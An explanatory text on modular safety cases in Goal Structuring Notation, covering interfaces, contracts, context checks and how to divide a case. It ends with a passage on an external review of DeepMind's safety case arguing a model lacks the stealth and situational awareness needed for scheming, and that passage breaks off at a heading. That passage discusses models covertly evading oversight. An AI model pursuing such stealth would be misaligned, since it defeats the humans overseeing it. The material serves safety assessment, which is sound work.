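Suppose Interlock has a public goal, G20: "The press will halt safely if anyone tampers with the safety cage." Press's author can place an away goal for G20 beneath G9, but may not add further support beneath the away goal, because the argument for G20 stays in Interlock. According to SCSC, by making the link the author asserts that G20 supports G9 and that the two goals' contexts are consistent.

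This ties Press to one supplier. The author could instead mark G9 as "to be supported by contract" and leave the source of support open. A contract could later connect G9 to G20, or to a goal in a rival supplier's module, without changing Press.

GSN has two views of a modular case. The argument view shows the elements inside one module. The architecture view shows only the modules, the contracts and the links between them. There, a SupportedBy link from Press to Interlock means that at least one goal or strategy in Press relies on at least one goal or item of evidence in Interlock. That link could represent twenty such connections, so a reviewer who challenges it has not yet identified a target.

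The architecture view can also make a sound argument look circular. Press relies on Interlock for the claim that the machine will halt, and Interlock might rely on Press for the claim that the power supply is stable. The links run in both directions, but the argument is not circular if the argument about the power supply does not depend on the interlock. Only the argument views can show whether it does.

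### What an interface contains

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a summary of the changes in Version 3, records that this version added an explicit definition of a module's interface. The table lists what the default interface must include, with invented entries for Interlock.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| The names and versions of the module and interface | Interlock, version 3, default interface |
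| Goals the module offers | G20, that the press halts safely after tampering |
| Goals that need support from elsewhere | The plant's power supply is stable |
| The context, assumptions and justifications relevant to each of those goals | The press operates from Monday to Friday |
| Evidence and context that other modules may cite | The interlock's test report |
| References to named elements, modules or contracts elsewhere | C1, the press design, in Press |

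The goals a module offers need not be at the top of its argument. For each one, the author has to list the context it inherits from higher up and any attached to it directly. Otherwise a reader of the interface could mistake a restricted claim for a general one.

Kelly had asked for more in 2001. His interface included all the context and evidence in the module, however deep in the argument it appeared. He cited the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the harm undeclared assumptions can do when engineers reuse a component. The first Ariane 5 broke up in 1996 after guidance software from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's flight path.

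SCSC's definition may miss assumptions of this kind. It requires the interface to include the context in scope for each listed goal, and context in GSN passes down an argument, not up. Suppose the supplier tested the interlock only below 30°C and recorded this as an assumption several levels beneath G20. The assumption limits what the tests can show about G20, but on a strict reading it is not in scope for G20. The supplier could then follow the standard and still leave the assumption out of the interface. Kelly's rule would require the supplier to include it, but the interface would be longer and reveal more of the argument.

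### The four checks

A contract records which goals in other modules support a goal, and why their contexts agree. The simplest contract is implicit, and an author creates it by linking to an away goal. SCSC would ideally like the author to back this up with a table. The table names the modules, pairs each goal that needs support with the goals that provide it, and lists the context and evidence judged consistent, along with the references between modules. If the goals do not match exactly, SCSC recommends a contract module, in which the author uses GSN to argue that the support is adequate.

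Whatever the form, SCSC asks for four checks:

1. **Goal matching.** Does a public goal in one module support, fully or partly, a goal that needs support in another? G20 has the same wording as G9, so this check is easy.
2. **Consistency of context.** Are the goals compatible in the contexts where their authors stated them? The check covers inherited context too.
3. **Cross-references.** Does every away element refer to something that exists? If Interlock refers to C1 in Press, the interface of Press has to include C1.
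4. **Sufficiency of support.** Are the supporting goals together strong enough? If Interlock had offered only the claim that the device cuts the power, this would not be enough for G9, because a heavy flywheel could keep the press moving.

Software can do most of the third check by comparing labels. The others need judgement, and checking consistency is often the hardest. One module may contain a list of the ways each component can fail, while another contains a fault tree. As Kelly points out, each includes a model of how the system behaves, and the two models may disagree. For example, one might treat two components as independent when the other shows that they share a part.

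Kelly's original procedure had only the first three checks. It allowed several modules to support a goal jointly, but it had no separate step to check whether their combined support was enough. Industrial use led to other changes, which Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*.

### A seven-day goal with five-day support

SCSC illustrates a failed contract with a goal that must hold seven days a week and a supporting goal whose context restricts it to Monday to Friday. In the press example, suppose the plant runs the press every day and says so in the context for G9. The supplier's argument for G20 relies on a technician who tests the interlock each morning from Monday to Friday, so the supplier restricts G20 to those days.

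A reviewer who reads each module separately finds a reasonable goal in Press, correctly marked as needing support, and a good argument for weekdays in Interlock, with its limits honestly stated. The wording of the goals matches and all the references work. The reviewer has to compare the modules' contexts to see that nothing in the case supports the claim that the press will halt on Saturday and Sunday.

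Let R be the set of days on which G9 has to hold and S the set of days on which G20 holds. The contract needs every day in R to be in S as well:

R ⊆ S

Here R has seven days and S has five, so the contract fails. SCSC states that it fails even if the argument is sufficient for Monday to Friday. A reviewer should therefore object to the contract rather than ask the supplier for better weekday tests, which would not help.

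There are several possible repairs. The supplier could have the interlock tested at weekends too and widen the context of G20. The plant could stop using the press at weekends and narrow the context of G9. The plant could also hire a second company to test the interlock at weekends and write a module about those tests. If S₂ is the set of days the second module covers, the condition becomes:

R ⊆ S ∪ S₂

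Each repair changes a different module, so the people involved have to agree on one before anybody edits the argument.

The example also shows that checking whether two contexts contradict each other is not enough. The seven-day and weekday contexts do not, since both are satisfied on a Tuesday. Kelly describes consistency as symmetric, meaning that if one module is consistent with another, the reverse is also true. Support is not symmetric, because a seven-day argument could support a weekday goal but a weekday argument cannot support a seven-day goal. The person checking the contract should ask whether the supporting goal holds in every situation where the supported goal must hold.

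### Three places for an objection

An objection to a modular case can apply to the inside of a module, its interface or a contract. The location helps determine who should answer the objection and who else needs to act.

| Place | Example | Who answers | When the rest can stay as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a module | The technician tested the wrong model of interlock | The author of Interlock | The repaired argument still supports G20 in the same context |
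| At an interface | The interface omits the 30°C limit | The author of Interlock | Every contract that uses G20 still holds with the limit included |
| In a contract | G20 covers five days and G9 needs seven | Whoever combined the modules | The repair changes no goal or context that another contract uses |

SCSC makes each module's author responsible for the accuracy of its interface. It does not name an owner for the contract, but the obvious candidate is the organisation that combines the modules (the plant, in the example), because it can see both interfaces. If nobody owns the contract, the supplier can correctly reply that Interlock never promised weekend cover, and Press's author can correctly reply that the supplier is responsible for testing the interlock.

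When an objection applies to the inside of a module, the module's author may be able to repair the argument without involving anyone else. The supplier could test the right model, replace the report and leave G20 alone. But Press's author cannot ignore the objection, because until the supplier finishes the repair, G20 may lack support, and so may G9 and the goals above it. Because of the contract, Press's author does not have to rewrite their argument, but the press may still be unsafe to run until the objection is resolved.

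If the new tests force the supplier to weaken G20, the interface changes and somebody has to check the contract again, though it may still hold. For example, a newly declared limit of 30°C would make no difference to a plant that never gets warmer than 25°C, as long as the plant's own module states this.

Kelly's avionics example shows how far a change can spread. It has four modules: one for the whole system, one each for applications A and B, and one for the interaction between them.

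- If engineers rewrite application A but it still meets its obligations to the other modules, only the module for A needs revision.
- If A also interacts with B in a new way, the interaction module needs another look too. The module for B can stay the same if the interaction module still gives it the same assurances.
- If engineers change how the system manages memory, the applications may be able to interfere with each other in new ways. This could affect all four modules.

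An objection can spread in the same way. A fault in A's test results may concern only A's author, but doubt about the memory system undermines something every application relies on. The savings also depend on the regulator. Kelly argues that certification must give credit for contracts that still hold after a change. If the regulator re-examined the whole case after every change, the developer would do the work of writing contracts and get little of the benefit.

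Some objections concern a subject that no module covers. Suppose a reviewer of the avionics case finds that nobody has considered whether A and B could interfere with each other. The arguments about A and B may both be sound within their own limits. The reviewer is objecting to the system module's inference that these arguments together show the system is safe, so that module's author has to answer the objection.

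### Context that nobody declared

The four checks compare only what authors have written down. If the supplier had forgotten to restrict G20 to weekdays, the contract would have passed all four. SCSC calls it "extremely difficult" to know which context is relevant and important enough to record for a complex system. A checklist can cover familiar mistakes, such as one team using metric units while another uses imperial. Subtler mismatches are easy to miss, such as testing on a processor with a different speed from the one in the finished product.

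Authors also have a reason to keep context broad, because narrow context makes a module harder to combine with others. In Kelly's example, one module assumes temperatures of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C, so they can be combined only for a temperature of exactly 20°C. Kelly advises authors to avoid unnecessary restrictions and compares a good module to a power adaptor that works anywhere between 110 and 250 volts. But the adaptor's maker has to qualify it across that whole range. If an author broadens a module's context without extending the evidence, the argument becomes less reliable, and a reviewer who sees only the interface cannot tell that the evidence is missing.

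### Arguments that reviewers cannot see

A module's author can share the whole argument or only an interface. SCSC's reasons for sharing only an interface include protecting intellectual property and sparing readers unnecessary detail. The author can also publish different interfaces for different parties. The plant might see only G20 and its context, while a company that makes the interlock's sensors sees only the goals its product has to support.

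An outside reviewer who sees only the interface can check whether G20 matches G9 and whether the declared contexts agree, but not whether the test report exists or supports G20. The reviewer can rebut G20 with their own evidence, such as a record of an interlock failure. They cannot find a weak inference inside the module, so they can only raise a suspicion about the hidden argument as a doubt about the public goal.

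Aliases make tracing even harder. When one module contains another, the outer module's author can publish a goal from the inner module under a new label. The default interface should maintain a full trace to the original goal, but an interface for a specific purpose need not. Without that trace, an outside reviewer can object to the published goal without knowing which module it came from, and someone inside the company has to trace the objection to the original.

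SCSC suggests a compromise in which the author shares all or part of the argument "for information only" and provides a separate interface for making connections. The reviewer can then inspect the reasoning, while other authors link only to the public goals. This suits a company that wants stable connections between modules, but not one that needs to keep the argument secret. A company that needs secrecy could show the full module to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Other reviewers would then depend on the assessor's judgement, so they would need to know which parts of the module the assessor had examined.

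### Version control that undoes the benefit

Modules save little work if every document has to cite the exact version of each document it relies on. When the supplier issues a new version of Interlock, the plant has to reissue Press just to update the citation, even if G20 and its context have not changed. In a large case, one small correction could lead to new versions of dozens of modules.

The problem is worse if two modules support each other. Suppose version 1 of Press and version 1 of Interlock cite each other. The supplier corrects a mistake and issues version 2 of Interlock, and the plant issues version 2 of Press to cite it. Interlock now cites an outdated version of Press, so the supplier has to issue version 3 of Interlock, and the cycle never ends.

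SCSC's solution is a separate document that lists which versions of the modules belong together. The modules refer to each other by name, so only the list changes when one of them gets a new version. The organisation can match this list to a particular version of the product, so that a reviewer knows which argument applies to which machine.

The list does not show that the contracts still hold, so somebody has to compare Interlock's old and new interfaces before adding the new version. SCSC also suggests that authors consider giving a public goal a new label if its scope or context changes. If the supplier restricted G20 to weekdays and renamed it G21, the plant's reference to G20 would fail the cross-reference check, and Press's author would have to review the goal. If the supplier kept the old label, the reference would still pass the check, and the plant's staff might never notice that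 the goal no longer covered weekends.

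## Choosing how to divide a safety case

The boundaries between modules in a modular safety case affect how many modules an objection damages, who has to repair them, and whether a reviewer can find a precise claim to object to. An author can place these boundaries awkwardly even if every contract is correct. Authors begin choosing them when they decide how to split the top goal.

### Building down from a claim

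SCSC describes a six-step method, taken from Kelly's thesis, for developing an argument from the top. In the press argument, the steps are:

1. State the goal (G1, that the press is acceptably safe to operate in the plant).
2. Give the context a reader needs to judge the goal (C1 to C3, on the press and the plant).
3. Choose a strategy for supporting the goal (S1, addressing each hazard, and S2, complying with each standard).
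4. Give the context for the strategy (C4 and C5, the lists of hazards and standards).
5. Write the goals that the strategy requires (G2 to G7), and repeat the steps for each one.
6. When a goal needs no further explanation, attach evidence to it (Sn11, the inspection report).

The author chooses the division at step 3, by asking what would convince a reader that the goal is true. Authors commonly split the goal into smaller claims, for example that each of three subsystems is safe, or restate it in terms closer to the evidence. In SCSC's example of restating, the claim that a plant meets a requirement for "defence in depth" becomes the claim that it has three independent protection systems. This gives a reviewer a more specific claim to dispute, although it does not divide the goal.

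Authors who work downward often find that the evidence they need is missing or doesn't fully cover the lowest claim. If they can't find more, SCSC advises them to weaken that claim to match the evidence, then recheck every higher claim that depends on it.

### Building up from the evidence

Engineers sometimes finish their tests and analyses before anyone asks for a safety case. The author can then work upward in seven steps: list the evidence, write the claim that each item directly supports, derive higher goals from those claims, describe the strategy behind each layer, add context, work back down to check for gaps, and join the result to a goal in a larger argument.

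SCSC's example starts with a fault tree analysis. Its conclusions support a claim that the dangerous failure rate is 1 in 100,000 per hour, and its introduction supports a claim that the engineers followed a company standard. Together, these claims support a higher goal, that the system meets its failure rate requirement. The author may then find two gaps when checking back down from that goal. The argument does not show that the analysts were competent, or that no single cause could make several components fail at once. If the author adds a goal for each gap, a reviewer can also direct an objection to that goal.

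SCSC recommends this method only to people experienced with GSN. The available evidence largely determines how the argument is divided, so the argument may cover only what the engineers happened to test. In the press example, an author who started from the inspection report would arrive at the claim about the cage, but nothing in the report would lead them to G9, the claim that the press halts if someone tampers with the cage. The author can see the omission when joining this argument to G3, which needs both claims. SCSC expects authors to combine the two methods this way and rarely to build a whole case from the evidence up.

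### Leaps between distant claims

With either method, an author may leave out steps that seem obvious. Suppose the author links G1, that the press is safe, directly to G8, that a cage surrounds the drive machinery. One reviewer thinks the hazard list is incomplete, another thinks the mesh is too wide, and a third points out that the cage does nothing about the plunger. All three have only that one link to challenge. Putting S1 and G3 back between the two goals separates the objections, so the second reviewer can challenge the step from the cage to G3, and the other two can challenge the step from the individual hazards to G1.

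A leap from a goal to its evidence has the same effect. SCSC shows the claim about defence in depth resting directly on the plant's design. Suppose a reviewer notices in the design documents that two protection systems share a power supply. The documents are accurate, so nothing is wrong with the evidence, and no claim mentions independence. If the author had included the goal about three independent systems, the reviewer could rebut it.

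Authors can also set the top goal at too low a level. SCSC gives the example of "Interlocks fitted to machinery" as a top goal when the real aim is to reduce the risk from a hazard. A reviewer may agree that the machine has interlocks but still think the risk is too high. The argument contains no claim that the risk is acceptable, so the reviewer may have to object to the case as a whole.

### Ways to divide an argument

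In *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, Kelly compares several ways of dividing a large case. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) also suggests dividing a case by stages of the system's life. Each way of dividing a case makes some objections easier to direct to their targets than others.

| Division by | Easier to challenge | Harder to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Whether the protections against one hazard are enough | A component that protects against several hazards |
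| System part | Whether a component does what its supplier claims | Hazards that arise between components |
| Safety function, such as emergency stopping | Whether the parts involved perform the function together | Conflicts between functions |
| Requirement | Whether the system obeys a particular rule | Whether the rules are enough to make it safe |
| Life-cycle stage | Whether the work at one stage was adequate | Claims about the design that later work could invalidate |
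| Type of evidence | Whether engineers used a method correctly | Whether all the evidence about one hazard is enough |

Kelly considers dividing a safety case by system part the simplest approach. It works well when different companies supply the parts, or when engineers build some parts to stricter standards than others. Dividing by hazard makes the safety reasoning easier to understand, but a hazard can involve several parts and teams, so a company might have to set up a team for each hazard to write the modules.

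Functions also span multiple components. If two functions can interfere with each other, the author can discuss this in each function's module or in a separate module. According to Kelly, the first is easier to understand and the second is easier to maintain.

SCSC gives an example of a safety case divided by both requirement and system part, in which three suppliers each provide one element of a system. A report allocates the security requirements among the elements, and each supplier argues that its element meets its share. A supplier can answer an objection about its own share. But if the report left out a requirement, all three arguments could be correct and the system could still be insecure, so a reviewer who suspects an omission should challenge the allocation.

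Dividing by life-cycle stage might produce separate modules for requirements, implementation, and operation and maintenance. A maintenance expert could then review one module, but might not know which design claims depend on it. Dividing by type of evidence has a similar drawback. A statistician could review all the probabilistic arguments together, but someone worried about one hazard would have to collect the relevant evidence from every module.

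An author can combine these divisions, as the press argument does with hazards and standards. Kelly also suggests separating the argument that engineers have identified all the hazards from the argument that they have controlled those they identified. The objections "you missed a hazard" and "your protection is too weak" then have different targets.

### When two hazards share a cage

In SCSC's press argument, the cage supports only G3, which concerns hands trapped in the drive machinery. Suppose the cage also supported G4, which concerns the operator's upper body.

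If the author divides the case by hazard, the claim about the cage appears in two modules. A reviewer who finds that the cage leaves one belt exposed has an objection to both modules, whose authors might revise them inconsistently. If the author divides the case by machine part, only the module on the drive machinery discusses the cage, so only that module needs revision. The press is equally dangerous under either division until someone fixes the cage.

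The result is different for an objection about how fast people move. Suppose a light curtain, which detects a hand crossing a beam, protects operators from the plunger. The engineers believe that a hand needs at least 0.5 seconds to travel from the curtain to the plunger. They allow 0.05 seconds for the curtain to detect the hand, 0.15 for the controller to respond and 0.3 for the brake to stop the plunger. A reviewer then shows that a quick operator can reach the plunger in 0.4 seconds:

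0.05 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.5 > 0.4

If the safety case is divided by hazard, all these figures belong in the module about hands and the plunger. If it is divided by machine part, the curtain, controller and brake each have a module, and the claims in all three are still true. The fault is in the top-level module, where the author inferred that the three times together were short enough. To repair it, the authors may have to agree on new limits for all three parts.

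| Objection | Modules to revise with division by hazard | Modules to revise with division by machine part |
|---|---|---|
| The cage leaves one belt exposed | 2: hands in the drive machinery, body in the drive machinery | 1: drive machinery |
| A hand reaches the plunger in 0.4 seconds | 1: hands and the plunger | Up to 4: curtain, controller, brake, top level |

Which division saves work depends on which objections are likely. Let p be the expected number of objections to the cage over the life of the press, and q the expected number about hand speed. If each objection about hand speed changes all four modules, the expected number of revisions is 2p + q for division by hazard and p + 4q for division by machine part. Division by machine part needs fewer revisions only if:

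p > 3q

The author could also divide by hazard but give the cage its own module, which both hazard modules use. If a repair to the cage left that module's public goal unchanged, each objection would require one revision, or p + q in total, but the author would have two more links between modules to check.

### What makes a good division

In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly borrows criteria for a good division from software design:

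- Each module has one concern, so its goals belong together.
- Coupling is low, which means that a module depends as little as possible on the contents of others.
- Interfaces are explicit, so nobody has to guess what a module needs or offers.
- Likely changes stay local, because the author keeps arguments that may change apart from those that probably won't.

Kelly also wants the boundaries to match the division of work between teams and companies, and to leave room for later additions.

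The wording of the goals at a boundary also affects coupling. Kelly advises authors to state the result they need and leave out how to achieve it. In the press case, "Operators cannot reach the drive machinery" would still hold if the plant replaced the cage with a solid wall, but "A cage surrounds the drive machinery" would not. Kelly also advises asking for what is acceptable rather than what is ideal. If stopping within 0.4 seconds is safe but the goal is to stop within 0.2, a reviewer could test a safe press and still rebut the goal.

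In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues use low coupling to choose between two ways of dividing a safety case. The case is for an aircraft system that selects and releases "stores", such as missiles and fuel tanks. The system's software has three main parts. In the first division, the module for each part also covers that part's interactions with the others. In the second, a separate module covers all the interactions.

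Bates and colleagues judge that both divisions keep related claims together, but they prefer the second because it needs fewer links between modules. With n modules, there are n(n − 1) references if each module has to refer to every other, but only n if each refers only to an interactions module.

| Number of parts | References without an interactions module | References with an interactions module |
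|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |

The engineers still have to analyse the same interactions. The second division only means that they argue about them in one place.

### Testing a division with change scenarios

It is difficult to tell in advance whether a division will be easy to maintain. Kelly therefore adapts a method that software designers use to compare designs. The author lists changes that could plausibly affect the case, such as a new hardware supplier, and works out which modules each one would disturb. Kelly sorts the results into three classes:

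- A local change affects one module.
- A non-local change affects several.
- An architectural change affects a large proportion of them.

Ideally, every plausible change would be local. In Kelly's avionics example, rewriting application A without breaking its contracts is a local change, but changing the memory management is architectural.

The author should also look for unrelated changes that affect the same module. If a new cage design and a new training law would both require changes to one module of the press case, that module may address two concerns and need splitting. The author can do the same check with likely objections, as in the comparison of cage and hand-speed objections above.

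The test depends on the list of scenarios. Jaradat (2015), in *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts*, warns that a complete list is hard to draw up and that a seemingly minor change can affect much of a case. Jaradat suggests using the system's fault tree to find the events where the smallest change has the largest effect. For example, if the press would still meet its safety target with ten times as many brake failures but not with twice as many light curtain failures, changes that affect the curtain deserve more attention.

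It helps to run the test before the design is final. SCSC suggests evaluating possible argument structures alongside possible system designs. If a design mixes two suppliers' software so thoroughly that nobody can tell whose code meets which requirement, the suppliers will struggle to write separate modules of the safety case.

### The avionics trials

The UK's Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and General Dynamics, tried modular safety cases on an aircraft that the Ministry of Defence was buying from BAE Systems. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial, which the ministry funded. The group wrote a modular case for the software in the aircraft's mission computer while the project prepared a conventional one, so the aircraft did not depend on the trial's success.

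The group wanted the cost of recertifying a system after a change to depend on the size of the change. Its member companies had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification.

The group based its modules on boundaries in the software design and chose the ones most likely to contain expected changes. For each piece of software, it recorded what the software guaranteed and what it depended on. Suppose element A guarantees a if x holds, and element B guarantees b if y and z hold. If a is enough to satisfy y, the two records combine to give:

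(x ∧ z) ⊃ b

An objection to x therefore threatens b as well as a, even though B's record does not mention x. This reasoning fails if someone overlooks a dependency. The group identified dependencies by hand and considered this adequate for the system, but Fenn and colleagues would want a more formal method where the risk was higher.

The first contracts between modules were tables of the kind Kelly had proposed. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn and colleagues report that these caused several problems:

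- The group was unsure what the tables had to cover and found it hard to fit in all the necessary information.
- The tables had nowhere to explain why a goal in one module supported a goal in another.
- They were separate from the GSN diagrams, so a reader of the argument could not see the links they recorded.

Goals that needed support from another module caused confusion too. If the author marked such a goal as undeveloped, readers could not tell whether it would be supported through a contract or was unfinished. If the author named the supporting module, the argument became tied to that module.

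The group replaced the tables with contracts written as GSN arguments, in which an author could add a strategy or justification. It also changed how it compared contexts, after finding that contexts from different subjects almost never match. For example, the operating system's module might refer to modes that do not appear in the applications' module. The group decided to check whether the supporting goal was sufficient in the context of the goal it supported, and whether all the contexts could be true at once. This check had to include limits stated deep inside a module. In one simplified example, a general claim about separating programs in memory was supported by an argument that covered only two memory partitions.

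As the number of modules grew, the overall structure became hard to follow. The group therefore placed every module inside exactly one containing module and forbade references to it from outside that container. This kept internal details out of the wider structure.

The trial showed that a modular case was feasible for this kind of system. Fenn and colleagues expected savings but did not measure them, and they give no figure for the extra work of writing the case. They were still developing their process for recertifying only the parts that a change affected. Because they started from an existing design, they could not test their belief that dividing the case earlier would bring greater benefits. They caution that a modular case may not be worth the effort for a small system or one that will hardly change.

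The group later developed its method into the Modular Software Safety Case process. In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat describe it as a way to handle changes in small steps instead of through occasional major updates. They illustrate it with a system that estimates fuel levels.

### Showing that the parts are enough

Even a careful division of a safety case may leave something out of the supporting goals or miss dangers that arise only when the parts are combined. The author therefore needs a separate argument to justify the division. In Assurance 2.0, the author makes this argument through side-claims.

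Suppose the author of the press case argues that the press is safe (P) because the drive machinery is safe on its own (A) and the plunger is safe on its own (B). The author can write one side-claim for completeness (K) and another for the absence of dangerous interactions (N):

(K ∧ N ∧ A ∧ B) ⊃ P

K is the claim that every hazard comes from the drive machinery, the plunger or a combination of the two. A reviewer could rebut it by pointing out that the control panel might give someone an electric shock. N is the claim that combining the two parts creates no new danger. Suppose the cage's interlock stops the motor by cutting power to the whole press, which also switches off the light curtain while the flywheel is still driving the plunger. Each protection works when tested alone, so a reviewer should direct this objection at N.

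Keeping K and N separate matters because they need different evidence. A second team could repeat the hazard analysis to check K, and engineers could test the press with both protections operating to check N. If the author combined them into the single claim that "the division is valid", a reviewer could not tell which of the two the evidence supported.

An author who uses GSN might record N as an assumption. SCSC does this in the example with three suppliers, which assumes that it is valid to argue about the three elements independently. A reviewer can disagree but has no supporting argument to examine. In Kelly's example, which argues for safety one function at a time, the strategy instead refers to a goal, "All functions are independent", and a separate module contains the argument for it. A reviewer can follow that argument down to its evidence and object to a particular part.

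The author often does not need to claim that a system's parts are completely independent, and that claim may be false. The parts of a press, for example, have to affect each other for the machine to work. In such cases, the author can claim instead that the interactions are safe and support that claim in a module.

### Whether safety can be assembled from parts

Some engineers doubt that any division can work. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact and not from the parts themselves. In the press example, the light curtain, controller and brake each stay within their time limits, but the operator can still lose a hand.

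Kelly quotes a British defence standard as stating that "it is impossible to present safety arguments about software in isolation". Rushby, in *Compositional Certification*, knew of no strict certification regime that endorsed building assurance from separately approved components. Because components can interact, regulators examined the whole system and the inside of every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, although it had some weaker arrangements for reusable software.

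Kelly accepts that safety depends on interactions but calls it a misconception that a modular case cannot address them. Interactions can have modules and claims of their own. Kelly's design for an avionics safety case has one module for intended interactions, such as one application sending data to another, and one for unintended ones, such as an application overwriting another's memory. Guidance on aviation software lists four routes for interference: shared hardware, control of one program by another, shared data, and hardware failures. An author could make each route a separate goal.

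Some interactions are hard to assign to a module. Kelly cites a European railway standard that describes a faulty processor flooding a shared data connection with messages. The engineers intended the connection but not the interference. The people writing the two interaction modules would have to agree who covers this case, or each might leave it to the other.

The avionics trials offer another answer to Leveson's objection. According to Fenn and colleagues, modules about physical parts of the system often contained no claims about safety, only claims that a component had certain properties. The group built the safety argument when it combined the modules. An author who works this way doesn't have to assume that a system is safe because its parts are safe.

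An interactions module can give objections about interactions a clear target, but engineers still have to find the interactions. Ten components form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more, too many to examine one by one. Engineers can reduce the problem by designing the system so that most interactions cannot happen, for instance by giving each program its own protected memory. Kelly acknowledges that authors can argue about parts separately only to the extent that the system keeps those parts independent. If the parts interact heavily, most of the argument may end up in the interactions module, and dividing the case will save little work.

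## The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026 by a team from outside Google DeepMind, reviews one of the company's AI safety cases. DeepMind had drawn its argument as a diagram of claims, so the reviewers could label each logical objection with the number of the claim it challenged. But several of their most serious findings have no claim number.

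### The case under review

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The case covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. DeepMind argued that the model would lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had the wrong goals. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model was aligned.

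The argument depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and seek more. The top claim, C1, is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Two branches support it:

- **C1.1:** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. DeepMind cited research literature and its own analysis of threats.
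- **C1.2:** The model lacks top human-level stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness. DeepMind cited five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Let H mean that the model causes severe harm, S that it has the stealth and A that it has the awareness. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the two branches are:

H ⊃ (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

If both are true, H is false. The logic of this step is sound, so a critic has to dispute a branch or show that C1 covers more than the two branches do.

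DeepMind set the level of stealth by comparing the model with an employee. It reasoned that company oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their employers, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

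The reviewers began by studying Assurance 2.0 and CAE, the notation they used to examine the argument. Each person then read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts. After that, the team divided up the structured work: checking the logic, modelling the system, working out how harm could arise, weighing the evidence and building arguments against the case. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, the reviewers followed Leveson's recommendation and set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy.

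Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, developed its method, Assurance 2.0, with Rushby. The review shows that a team can use the method on an AI safety case, but no second team used another method for comparison, so it can't show that Assurance 2.0 finds more than a careful reading would.

### Twenty numbered defeaters

The label D1.1.1.2-1 means the first defeater, or objection, to claim C1.1.1.2. Removing the last digit of a claim's number gives the claim above it, so an objection to C1.1.1.2 could also weaken C1.1.1, C1.1 and C1.

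| Claim | Subject of the claim | Defeaters | Already noted by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The model cannot cause severe harm | 1 | 0 |
| C1.1 | Severe harm requires both abilities | 3 | 0 |
| C1.1.1.1 | How models compare with people under oversight | 3 | 3 |
| C1.1.1.2 | Whether ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm | 1 | 0 |
| C1.1.1.3 | Whether oversight of models is as strong as oversight of people | 2 | 2 |
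| C1.1.2 | Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | 2 | 0 |
| C1.2.1.1 | The stealth tests reflect the ability that real scheming needs | 2 | 1 |
| C1.2.1.2 | The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | 2 | 2 |
| C1.2.2 | The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | 1 | 0 |
| C1.2.2.1 | A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | 2 | 1 |
| C1.2.2.2 | The model fails the awareness tests | 1 | 1 |
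| **Total** | | **20** | **10** |

Both totals depend slightly on how one counts. D1.2.2.2-1 repeats D1.2.1.2-1 for the other set of tests, so counting the two as one gives 19 doubts, of which DeepMind had noted 9. The reviewers count as their own the doubt that the pass mark for the awareness tests was arbitrary (D1.2.2-2), but they report elsewhere that DeepMind had called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Counting that doubt as one DeepMind had noted would make the second total 11 out of 20.

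Two labels are also missing. The defeaters of C1.1.2 and C1.2.2 both start at number 2, with no explanation. The reviewers may have merged or withdrawn the first defeater in each list.

The doubts DeepMind had noted all concern claims low in the argument, about its tests and its comparison with employees. Of the 10 it had not noted, 7 concern claims higher up, including all 4 against C1 and C1.1. DeepMind may have found it easier to question its evidence than its framing of the argument, but one safety case is not enough to establish a pattern.

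All 20 defeaters are numbered by claim, even though CAE has separate nodes for arguments and evidence, so the numbering can hide an objection's real target. For instance, D1.1.2-3 is the objection that the literature does not show the expert consensus DeepMind relied on. This undercuts the link from the literature to C1.1.2 but does not rebut the claim. The list includes suggested repairs for some defeaters, but no severity ratings or replies from DeepMind.

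### A top claim that is too broad

D1-1 is the objection that C1 covers more than the argument beneath it does. DeepMind's argument is about severe harm from scheming by a model used inside the company. C1 does not mention scheming, so read literally, it also covers criminal misuse or an honest mistake with terrible results. C1 is also worded more confidently than the paper's abstract, where DeepMind calls the model "almost certainly incapable".

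The reviewers recommend either narrowing C1 or adding arguments about the other ways harm could occur. They understood from DeepMind that the broad wording was intentional, because the company assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If DeepMind keeps the wording, its claims about oversight must also cover accidents and misuse. Narrowing C1 would be much less work, and most of the argument below it could stay as it is.

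### An "or" that should be an "and"

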